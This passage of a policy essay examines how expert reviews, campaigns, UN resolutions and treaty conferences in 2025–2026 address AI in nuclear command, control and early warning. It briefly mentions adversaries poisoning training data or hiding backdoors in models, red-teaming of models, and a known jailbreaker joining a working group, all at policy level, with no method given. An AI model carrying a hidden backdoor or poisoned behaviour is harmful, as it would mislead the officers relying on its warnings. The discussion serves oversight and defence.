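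Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits that commission with more than 50 steps to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Outsiders can trace only a few of them. The clearest case is the coded locks on submarine missiles, which the Navy finished adding in 1996 or 1997. The commission also studied devices that would destroy a missile launched by mistake, but little public information exists on what it recommended or whether anyone acted on it. Four of its other ideas appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991. Since the commission was still at work then, the Nuclear Threat Initiative cannot tell which influenced the other, or whether both were stating common sense.

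Congress ordered the second review in section 1644 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, which required the defense secretary to arrange an "independent review of the safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems, conducted in a similar way to the first. The Biden administration's nuclear posture review confirmed that the independent review would cover NC3 and the systems that detect attacks. Berghofer calls the reviewers in both cases "semi-independent" because they had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear enterprise.

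The public has learned little else. The European Leadership Network's project page, *Nuclear failsafe review*, gave summer 2024 as the expected publication date. The reviewers finished in 2024, but no results have appeared. Accounts differ on whether Congress has heard them. NTI, which worked with Congress on the mandate, says it has, while Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. NTI is probably the better source, since Berghofer was only inferring. As of that month, the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review or what it would do with the findings.

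It is also unclear how closely the reviewers looked at AI. Congress justified the new review by citing threats from the "cyber, space, and information warfare domains". Reviewers could have included machine learning under cyber or information warfare, or left it out. This is partly why NTI now asks for "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear state. These would have to establish where AI is in use, including in the intelligence and conventional systems around NC3, and which of Williams's three assumptions still hold there. For the last review, NTI wanted the president to set the direction, reviewers to consider policy and procedure as well as hardware, and Congress to check the results. Reviewers who covered policy could ask whether a doctrine leaves officers enough time to question the software, which testing the software alone would not reveal.

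A state can hold a review without negotiating with anyone, which is much of its appeal. NTI and its partners have run workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Independence may be the hardest part of the review for other states to adopt. France sets out its safeguards in its Defence Code, separates those who secure the weapons from those who would carry out an order, and reports to parliament. But French officials regard this system as specific to France and tend to avoid the term "fail-safe". In Britain, a secretive group audits the deterrent for weaknesses. Berghofer found only one time in recent years when the subject came up in Parliament, after a question from Lord Browne, who is also one of the leaders of the Euro-Atlantic group that campaigns for the reviews.

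### Testing the software and its users

A review every thirty years cannot keep up with software that changes every few months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo by a fellow on a six-month, part-time programme, proposes a standard set of tests that officials would apply whenever they considered a new AI system. It would look for three kinds of failure:

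- A model may confidently produce false information. Testers would measure how often this happens under realistic conditions, using military data where necessary.
- Operators may trust the model too much. Testers would watch them use it when tired, distracted or under pressure.
- An enemy may tamper with the training data, hide a back door in the code or feed the model misleading inputs. Testers would simulate such attacks and see how both the system and its operators responded.

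The second test would be especially valuable because it would measure automation bias in people involved in nuclear command, while most existing evidence comes from other fields. The memo recommends stricter oversight of early warning and decision support than of, for example, software that models how warheads age.

The proposal comes from outside government but would leave the review to government bodies. Strategic Command would write the framework with the agency that looks after the warheads, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which has no members who specialise in AI. These changes would bring AI knowledge to the nuclear staffs from elsewhere in the Pentagon, but Strategic Command would help write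 the test, help run it and use the system that passed. An independent panel could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing some of the test cases and keeping them from the developers.

The United States already has a similar kind of review for warheads. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a summary of US law, the head of each nuclear weapons laboratory must appoint a red team from the other two laboratories to challenge the laboratory's yearly assessment of the weapons. An earlier provision, which CustomsMobile reproduces, went further and set up a panel of private citizens with technical knowledge of nuclear weapons to examine the certification process every year. Extending that practice to warning software would apply the same principle with a new kind of expert.

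### The institute's working groups and fellowship

The Institute for Security and Technology tries to get the two professions to talk to each other. Its initiative on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has working groups on competition between states, perspectives from different countries, technical trends, and norms. According to the institute's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), 83 people attended a meeting of the whole project in May 2026. The institute planned to deliver final recommendations by late 2026 for an audience including the Pentagon, Strategic Command, the National Security Council and the leading AI companies.

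The members have more varied backgrounds than the word "expert" might lead readers to expect. The technical group includes a hacker, listed under the pseudonym Pliny the Elder, who is known for getting AI models to break their own rules. That skill is close to the knowledge Williams thinks nuclear staffs lack. Hayes, the critic of Strategic Command's testing, belongs to another group. The Indian scholar Manpreet Sethi and the Russian researcher Oleg Shakirov are in the group on global perspectives.

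An executive committee of eight oversees the groups. It includes Shanahan, a second retired Air Force general, the head of an institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, a vice-president of the defence contractor Leidos and a serving official who manages nuclear programmes. The committee checks research priorities for "operational relevance" and gives feedback meant to make the recommendations practical. This should make the advice easier to use, but it also lets people from the institutions under study steer the groups away from unwelcome questions.

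The institute's fellowship addresses a weakness in the case for outside review, which is that many outsiders also know too little. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded it because, according to the grant notice *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025), most nuclear experts in civil society and universities lack the technical fluency to assess AI's effects. The Institute for Security and Technology chose the 26 fellows in the first class from more than 100 applicants, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). They include people from the US armed forces, civilian agencies and national laboratories, and they spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area learning about the AI industry. The fellows do not carry out reviews, but some may later be able to.

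### An observatory for nuclear energy

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) is about nuclear energy, not nuclear weapons. (This is Elizabeth Williams of the Australian National University, not Isabelle Williams of NTI.) The paper proposes an international body that would survey researchers, power companies and regulators every year about their use of AI and publish the results online. The body would also hold workshops where AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public would try to agree on norms.

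Verma and Williams's reasoning about early design choices applies well to warning systems. Engineers at Fukushima settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and both choices contributed to the severity of the 2011 accident. Setting the alarm threshold in a warning system is a similar choice. Verma and Williams also want everyone in the sector to declare when they use AI in their work, much as Shanahan wants for intelligence assessments.

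The survey would transfer badly to nuclear systems. A power company can describe its software in broad terms without revealing a trade secret, but an officer who described a warning system in broad terms might be committing a crime. A confidential review board is more promising, and the two researchers say they will explore one for work that people cannot discuss openly. The board would see the details and publish only trends and recommendations. Unlike the other proposals, the researchers' proposal would let the public's hopes and fears inform every part of the system, so it rests only partly on the argument from expertise.

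### Small circles and shared funders

Critics of expert review can point out that the same people and funders recur. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation funded both the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the European Leadership Network to work on fail-safe reviews, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Carnegie Corporation funds the fellowship. It also issued the call that led to the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the European Leadership Network and a Berkeley laboratory on options for making AI safer in nuclear operations. Longview Philanthropy funds the institute's working groups. Longview's Carl Robichaud, who co-led its nuclear grants, had previously run Carnegie's nuclear programme, as he explained in *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

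Careers overlap too. Besides sitting on the institute's committee, Shanahan was the main speaker at the Arms Control Association's September event, *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Jill Hruby, who co-wrote the Hruby and Miller paper for NTI, was a fellow there until July 2021. She then became under secretary for nuclear security at the Energy Department, responsible for the agency that maintains the warheads. None of this is improper, but ten reports from such a circle may contain far fewer than ten independent opinions. People who hope to return to government also have a reason not to conclude that it should keep AI out of NC3 altogether.

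One reply is that very few people understand both subjects, so some overlap is unavoidable. Another is that funding does not determine conclusions. The US State Department sponsored the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), but it also supported a project that included a report for the European Leadership Network recommending a halt on high-risk uses until states agreed on a framework for judging the risks. This supports the second reply, but it is only one example. Including critics and foreigners, as the working groups do, is a better answer if they can publish their disagreements. The 1992 committee took account of dissent, but outsiders cannot read most of what it wrote.

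### Experts with something to sell

AI companies know the most about how their own models fail, but they profit when governments buy those models. Verma and Williams warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They attribute this to too little financial, legal and organisational separation between regulators and industry, and they propose building up independent bodies with enough skilled staff of their own. This will be slow and expensive if companies employ most of the specialists.

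In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones (2025) argues that nuclear experts should invite company staff to workshops and unofficial diplomacy, and teach them about catastrophic nuclear risks. He also mentions that AI experts reportedly trust non-governmental and international organisations more than private companies. His proposal is sensible if the aim is to exchange knowledge, but it becomes risky when the same employees help to decide whether a product is safe enough.

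Defenders of industry experts can cite the commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, which in 2021 recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI companies lose very little revenue by promising to keep machines away from launch orders, because governments were not planning to buy machines for that purpose. They buy AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. Evidence that company experts had advised a government against buying one of those systems would better support the defenders' case.

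As a compromise, engineers from one AI company could red-team another company's model, as scientists from one weapons laboratory do for another's warhead. A rival has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them, so someone without a stake in the sale would still have to judge the results. Engineers from the company under review could give evidence and answer questions without having a vote.

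### Advice that officials can ignore

Even an excellent review achieves nothing if officials ignore it. The government has not made public what it did with the 2024 findings, and nobody has to reply to the institute's recommendations. A review did lead to coded locks on submarines, but the defense secretary had asked for that advice, and Nunn, who wanted the review, chaired the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon.

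Congress could make advice harder to ignore without making it binding. It could require the defense secretary to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date and to publish whatever part of the answer is safe to release. It could also replace occasional reviews with a permanent body. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Annual Report to Congress* (1993) describes one, an independent board that advises the president and the energy secretary on public health and safety at nuclear weapons plants. Unlike a committee that disbands after its report, a similar board for NC3 software could check each year what had been done about its earlier advice.

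The defense secretary could still reject all of the board's recommendations, and a board that relied on the government for access might be reluctant to complain loudly. Experts who lose patience can appeal to the public, as the laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists behind the Rome Declaration did in July 2026.

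## The case for campaigns and treaties

Disarmament campaigners treat appeals to the public as their main method, while many experts treat them as a last resort. They argue that civil society achieves most by changing law and opinion from outside government. They think nuclear states will not open their own processes to people who object to the weapons, and that a campaigner who did get a seat on an official panel might lend approval to weapons that governments should abolish.

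The worry that consultation lends approval resembles Scarry's objection to oversight. A government that had consulted churches, doctors and peace groups about its warning software could cite their involvement in its favour, even if it had ignored all their advice. Mexico raised a similar objection in May 2026, when it warned that calls for dialogue among the nuclear powers might "idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons" (quoted in Rauf 2026, *The Bomb Wins Again*).

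Campaigners who demand that humans, rather than AI, control nuclear weapons may seem to accept the weapons under human control. They and sympathetic governments usually respond by pairing each demand about AI with a demand for abolition. This keeps their position consistent, though a newspaper reader may notice only the demand about AI.

### How campaigners gain access to UN forums

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no vote at the United Nations, and states decide how much of a meeting NGOs can attend. Many NGOs hold consultative status, a form of accreditation that gives their staff passes to UN buildings. The UN's Economic and Social Council grants this status on the advice of a committee of 19 states. Treaty conferences accredit NGOs separately.

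Once admitted, NGOs can do more in some forums than in others. At conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they can watch open meetings, collect documents, hand out their own material and speak at a session set aside for them. States can close the other meetings, and they tend to do so when bargaining starts. The last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference ended with closed negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations or a decision*.

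The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is more open to NGOs than the NPT. Article 8 requires its members to invite relevant NGOs to their meetings as observers. NGOs can speak at these meetings and submit working papers, short documents that put a proposal or an analysis on the conference's record. Only governments can submit working papers at an NPT conference, so a campaigner with a proposal has to find a government willing to put it forward.

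The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, holds a civil society session every year. At the 2025 session, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines told delegates that humanitarian obligations matter most in wartime, according to the editorial *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025). Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, published the editorial in the newsletter it produces during the committee's meetings. The League also sent the UN Secretary-General its views on military AI for a report on the subject.

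Speeches may matter less than help with drafting. A small country may have one diplomat covering every disarmament topic, and that person will welcome a ready-made sentence, a legal opinion or the history of an earlier text. During the 2026 NPT conference, Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, sent diplomats in Vienna a paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of the last two drafts, showing which commitments had disappeared.

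Such help is useful only to governments that want it, so campaigners build relationships with willing states. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) held a forum in New York on 29 November 2026, the day before the TPNW conference opened. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) describes a panel that included Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, and Laura Boldrini, a member of the Italian parliament. Fausto warned that the speed of AI could leave less time to deliberate and to calm a crisis, though he accepted that AI might also identify threats more accurately. Fausto and Boldrini were useful to ICAN in different ways, because Mexico had already taken the subject to the General Assembly, while Italy hosts American nuclear bombs and has not joined the TPNW.

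### The campaign for the ban treaty

The campaign for the TPNW used all these methods. ICAN, launched in 2007, united hundreds of groups behind a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons outright. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. This focus changed who counted as an expert, because doctors, Red Cross staff and survivors know more about burns and radiation than the military planners who know most about deterrence.

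Supporters then took the question to the General Assembly. NPT conferences work by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, but in the Assembly a majority can act. The Assembly voted in 2016 to begin negotiations, which the nuclear-armed states boycotted. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty, and it came into force in January 2021.

No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and campaigners did not expect one to join soon. They hoped the treaty would make the weapons disreputable, so that allies, banks and eventually voters would withdraw their support. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines was an important precedent, but it now looks weaker because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have begun to leave it. According to Bjertén and Varella, the five countries cited defence needs and Russia's war against Ukraine. Governments that give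 up a landmine ban when they feel threatened may be even less willing to accept a ban on nuclear weapons.

The TPNW does not mention AI, but Article 1 forbids members to assist anyone in activities that the treaty prohibits, including possessing nuclear weapons. A member could interpret this as barring its companies and universities from supplying software, including AI, for another country's NC3. For now such a rule would change little, since the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which are not members.

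### Resolution 80/23, clause by clause

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution Mexico had proposed on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution has nine introductory clauses and four numbered paragraphs.

In the introduction, the Assembly first reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody will use them, then recalls its 1978 appeal to states to consider ways of preventing nuclear war. In the third clause it asks for "effective, concrete and transparent" measures to reduce risk in the meantime, but adds that these are no substitute for disarmament. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" occurs four times in the two-page text. This wording lets states that want abolition vote for safer command systems without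 appearing to accept the weapons.

The next three clauses set out the danger. States are putting AI into more and more military systems. The Assembly fears that AI in NC3 could reduce human control, distort the information that leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond. It also lists technical problems, including malfunction, intrusion and hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. The list includes automation bias, but the Assembly's description of it is confused. It says the bias affects training data and the design of algorithms, whereas the term usually means a tendency of the people who use the machine. A government that followed the wording literally might audit its data without testing the officers who use the system.

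Two clauses then cite promises by nuclear states. One is the 2024 statement by China and the United States on the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other is the broader 2022 commitment, which the clause attributes only to France and the United Kingdom, leaving out the United States. In the last introductory clause, the Assembly welcomes possible uses of AI in verifying disarmament.

The numbered paragraphs contain the decisions:

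1. The Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
2. It "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice. The policies should also rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. States should voluntarily tell relevant forums how they are carrying this out, "without prejudice to national security".
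3. It "stresses the urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

The resolution's first paragraph uses a strong verb but is not binding, because the General Assembly can only recommend policy to its members. Its scope is wider than that of the statement by China and the United States, which covers only the decision to fire. The paragraph covers NC3 systems, so a state that let software run its nuclear communications unsupervised would go against the resolution but not the statement. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers early warning, because many definitions of NC3 include the sensors but the resolution never mentions them.

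The Assembly controls its own agenda, so the fourth paragraph had a practical effect. An agenda item gives states an occasion to debate the subject or propose another resolution, though it doesn't oblige them to do either. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary for a Singapore research school, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) consider this continuing discussion the resolution's main achievement. They point out that states still have to agree on what human control means and what counts as oversight.

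### What a published policy would give the public

The second paragraph matters most for public participation. A citizen who wants to know how a government uses AI in early warning now has to piece it together from testimony and contracts. A published policy would at least give citizens a text to examine.

The usefulness of a government's policy on human control would depend on its detail. In an invented example, one government writes, "A human will always make the decision," and another writes, "Operators will see each sensor's report separately, and no program that learns from data will set the alarm threshold." Outsiders could never catch the first government breaking its promise. Under the second policy, a legislator could ask whether new software merges the sensor reports, and an engineer could question whether separate displays are enough. The Assembly's request that policies put control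 into practice seems to call for something like the second policy.

Governments have several ways to avoid giving that much detail. Each decides for itself what national security allows, and reporting to other forums is voluntary. Britain and France could answer that they have already published their commitment. The request also addresses "nuclear-weapon States", which in the NPT means only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say that the request does not apply to them. A published policy shows only what a government has promised, and somebody with access to the software would still have to check whether it conforms to the policy.

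### How states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the other three as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought the debate premature, while the United States, Britain and France wanted the text to recognise AI's benefits for NC3.

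Two other votes that day help to explain the result. A general resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, and France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. They apparently objected to the nuclear text, not to any UN discussion of military AI. The yearly resolution supporting the TPNW passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. It had about as many supporters as the resolution on NC3 but five times as many opponents. Most of the difference probably comes from countries under American nuclear protection, which oppose a ban on nuclear weapons but abstained on the NC3 resolution. If so, those governments are the campaigners' best prospects, since they could support human control without rejecting deterrence.

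Mennesson and Harjani see the opposition as a sign that even a nonbinding resolution can create expectations that nuclear states would rather avoid. They may be right, but a no vote is weak evidence of influence. A state might vote no because it fears the resolution's effects, or because voting no has no consequences for it. A better test is whether any of the nine nuclear-armed states publishes a more detailed policy than it had before.

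### The NPT conference of 2026

The same demand did worse at the NPT Review Conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The first draft of its final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. Many delegations supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Several said the draft did too little about AI in NC3, and several wanted it to explicitly require nuclear states to keep decisions on nuclear use under effective human control.

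The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four revisions of the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) recounts that the last one no longer contained the reference to human control or the measures against interference in command and control. A milder passage on discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies remained. Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. Under the consensus rule, one determined opponent can block a text. But the president was also shortening the whole document, and Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* describes how he cut long and detailed lists, so Russia's resistance may not be the only explanation.

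The conference failed for reasons other than AI. Viet never put the final draft to delegates for adoption, and an important obstacle was a line stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text and that Iran refused to accept this (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). An agreement on Iran would not have restored the commitment to human control, which had already been dropped. The next review conference is not until 2031.

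The last draft would also have reduced outside scrutiny. Rauf reports that it moved discussions with nuclear states about their transparency from open plenary meetings to private ones. NGOs can watch a plenary, so this would have removed one of their few chances to hear nuclear states answer questions. Rauf quotes observers from Reaching Critical Will, who thought the document read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it.

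### The TPNW conference of 2026

Members of the TPNW held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Associated Press, in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) reports 75 member states, 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty, and 46 observers.

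In their declaration, the members warned that using AI and other new technologies in nuclear command, control, communications and early warning could increase nuclear risks, and called on nuclear states to ensure human control. By naming early warning, they removed the doubt that resolution 80/23 leaves. They also denounced "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). That denunciation makes it nearly impossible for a nuclear state, or an ally that relies on one, to endorse the whole declaration.

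| Meeting | Part played by nuclear-armed states | How it decides | What happened to human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Six voted against, three abstained | Majority vote | Adopted in a resolution that is not binding |
| NPT conference, May 2026 | The five NPT nuclear states negotiated | Consensus | In the first draft but not the last; no document adopted |
| TPNW conference, December 2026 | None attended | Consensus in practice | Adopted in the final declaration |

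In these three meetings, the language on human control stayed in the text only where nuclear states could not block it. This is awkward for campaigners, because nuclear states find those texts the easiest to ignore. States without nuclear weapons give up nothing when they ask others to keep theirs under human control.

ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, said the conference had nevertheless influenced nuclear states. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and that France had widened its compensation law for victims of its own tests in the week of the conference. The timing suggests a link, but governments take months or years to prepare inquiries and laws, and these had domestic supporters too. Both also concern harm from past tests, and compensating victims is much easier for a nuclear power than changing its warning system or letting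 outsiders examine it.

The conference may prove more useful for its institutions. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, writes that members made their 15-person Scientific Advisory Group permanent. The group could study AI in NC3 from public evidence and advise governments that have no specialists. It would have no access to secret systems but could suggest what a good national policy should contain.

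### From Chicago to Rome

Treaties need public support, and two assemblies of Nobel laureates have tried to build it. One of them brought about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts to Chicago in July 2025, on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. In its declaration, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asked nuclear states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" over nuclear command and to give leaders more time to judge whether information was reliable. It also asked scientists, civil society and religious communities to pressure leaders, because it thought the main obstacle was a lack of political will.

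The Chicago declaration also calls on every nuclear state to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force, because people, like machines, make mistakes. In the United States and Britain, where one person can order a launch, this would be a larger reform than any promise to keep a human in the loop.

The next assembly was bigger and gave AI a central place. More than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, from 14 to 16 July 2026. They included laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics; religious leaders; nuclear specialists from more than 30 institutions; and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). One of the organising partners was Pugwash, an organisation of scientists founded in the 1950s to work against nuclear war (Pugwash, *Global Nobel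 Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*). More than a dozen laureates signed the resulting Rome Declaration (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

The declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles. Those closest to NC3 call for:

- a rule that no automated system ever makes the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon
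- an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems
- fail-safe reviews in nuclear states
- lower alert levels, longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning
- negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

Other passages concern AI in general, including a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced systems.

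The treaty proposal goes further than the Chicago declaration, which called for nuclear states to ensure human control but not for a treaty on AI. But the word "reckless" is vague. Every government believes it is integrating AI carefully, and the signatories do not say which uses they would forbid. The TPNW is much easier to apply because it bans possession outright. A treaty on AI could be similarly clear if it named the functions machines may not perform, such as transmitting a launch order that no person has approved. Negotiators would find it harder to write rules for warning software, since the same program can help an officer notice a false alarm or lead the officer to believe one.

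The Rome meeting also departed from a strict outsider strategy. Fail-safe reviews require cooperation with defence ministries, and the guests included staff of OpenAI, which supplies models to American nuclear weapons laboratories. Campaigners who worry about lending approval to governments might worry about doing the same for companies. The organisers could answer that company staff know how the models fail, and that a public declaration commits them to more than a private meeting would. But the staff who attended did not necessarily commit their employers to anything.

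The declaration supports public participation but is vague about how it would work. The signatories say that young people "must be empowered to engage" with nuclear weapons, AI and other catastrophic threats, and they want "inclusive participation across all regions, cultures, and communities". They also recognise that these threats often harm people who have no access to the technologies or control over them. Van Buuren makes a similar argument about people at risk who have no vote. The signatories list education, mentorship and partnership between generations as ways to support participation. These would prepare people to take part, but the declaration does not propose a body for them to join or require any government to answer them.

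The main criticism of the declaration was that it needed follow-up. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called it a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on what came next. He wanted governments and international organisations to turn its principles into rules, and developers to make the relevant systems transparent. Clarke writes that the organisers themselves recognised the need for urgent action.

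Negotiating a new treaty would take years, and one that nuclear states refused to join would have the same weakness as the TPNW. In the meantime, campaigners could make the smaller request that nuclear states publish detailed policies of the kind resolution 80/23 requests. Any nuclear state could do this without waiting for its rivals, and people in that country could push for it through questions in parliament, election campaigns and the press.

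## The case for keeping decisions within government

Several of the governments that declined to support resolution 80/23 promised human control of nuclear weapons when they explained their votes, and none argued that machines should have control. People who want to keep nuclear decisions within government think a state's own leaders, officers and legislators should work out how to fulfill that promise, and discuss it with other states when they judge it safe.

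Some arguments for keeping decisions within government cover more decisions than others. A good reason to exclude outsiders from the launch decision may not apply to doctrine and alert levels, to the design, purchase and testing of systems, or to the rules that states make with one another.

### What governments said about resolution 80/23

On 31 October 2025, after a committee of the General Assembly had approved a draft resolution, France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) objected in one sentence that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 commitment to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration therefore endorsed the broad version of human control while opposing the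 resolution.

The complaint about benefits explains little by itself. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records that Australia also wanted more about the opportunities AI might bring, yet voted in favour. So did Switzerland, which thought the text could have shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The three Western nuclear states may also have disliked the request to publish national policies, but they did not mention it.

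Russia gave fuller reasons. Its delegate said that it was counterproductive to separate nuclear AI from the wider balance between nuclear powers, and that such "extremely sensitive issues" belonged primarily in talks among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the draft premature because states do not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment could be interpreted in different ways. This objection is partly right, but the resolution asks states to develop common understandings. In the Assembly, eight states voted against even the paragraph that put the subject on the next session's agenda, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). It lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea, the other nuclear-armed opponents.

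Among the states that abstained, India (2025) said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It thought that AI might improve NC3, that the subject needed more deliberation, and that "a technology, as a whole, should not be stigmatized". Mennesson and Harjani report that Pakistan, by contrast, found the text too narrow because it left out nuclear risks from AI beyond NC3, and that it also thought the text overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose about them. They say only that China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear states.

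The United States made a harsher complaint that autumn about a "global governance regime" for AI. It was explaining its vote on the separate resolution about military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

### What an enemy could learn

Anyone who knows how a warning system fails can plan an attack around the failure. If a hypothetical system misses one attack in ten, an enemy who doesn't know which attacks it misses faces a 90% chance of detection. But an enemy who learned which heat signatures the software discards could try to imitate them, and the 90% figure would no longer be reliable. Someone who knew what triggers an alarm could also set one off deliberately.

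Machine learning gives adversaries another way to attack a system, through its training data. Mennesson and Harjani warn that tampering with this data might stay hidden until a crisis. An adversary would first have to find out where the data came from or who handled it, and even a routine contract notice could help by naming the company to hack.

These are strong reasons to keep design, testing, and launch codes and procedures secret. They are also reasons not to publish exactly how a warning system balances missed attacks against false alarms, even if that would be useful to citizens. They are much weaker reasons for secrecy about doctrine, since an enemy cannot hack a government's decision to stop relying on launch on warning. For agreements between states, they matter mainly if one side wants to inspect the other's software. They do not rule out review by people with security clearances,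 who can study a weakness without publishing it.

### The uses of uncertainty

Deterrence may work better when an enemy cannot predict the response. For this reason, the United States refuses to say whether it would launch on warning, and a detailed account of its warning software might reveal the answer. If a government announced that its officers must spend at least ten minutes comparing sensor reports before they call the president, a rival with submarines near the coast would learn that its missiles could land before that call.

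States with small arsenals have more reason for secrecy, because a rival that could find all their missiles might hope to destroy them. China told the committee that openness should be voluntary and allow for differences in the size of nuclear forces, in policy and in security conditions. China was objecting to Japan's yearly disarmament resolution, but the same reasoning would apply to the text on AI, and it may also explain Pakistan's remark about disclosure.

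The case for keeping rivals uncertain applies mostly to doctrine and launch, and to design choices that would reveal either. A rival who is unsure what the president would do may hold back, but doubts about whether the president's software works may frighten that rival into acting early. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary by Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributes a similar worry to states without nuclear weapons. These states argue that the difficulty of verifying how far others have integrated AI worsens the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm its neighbours.

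Nuclear states apparently see little deterrent value in leaving rivals unsure whether a person makes the final decision, since so many have promised that one will.

### Authority that voters have already given

In a democracy, voters choose the people who run nuclear policy and can replace them. A campaign group answers to its members and donors. A citizens' assembly resembles the population, but most people had no part in choosing its members and cannot remove them. On this view, an official who gives such a group special influence reduces everyone else's. France, Britain and the United States framed nuclear use as a matter of authority when they referred to "sovereign decisions". Patil and Rawat expect little automation in India's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in the near future, partly because political control over nuclear weapons takes priority there.

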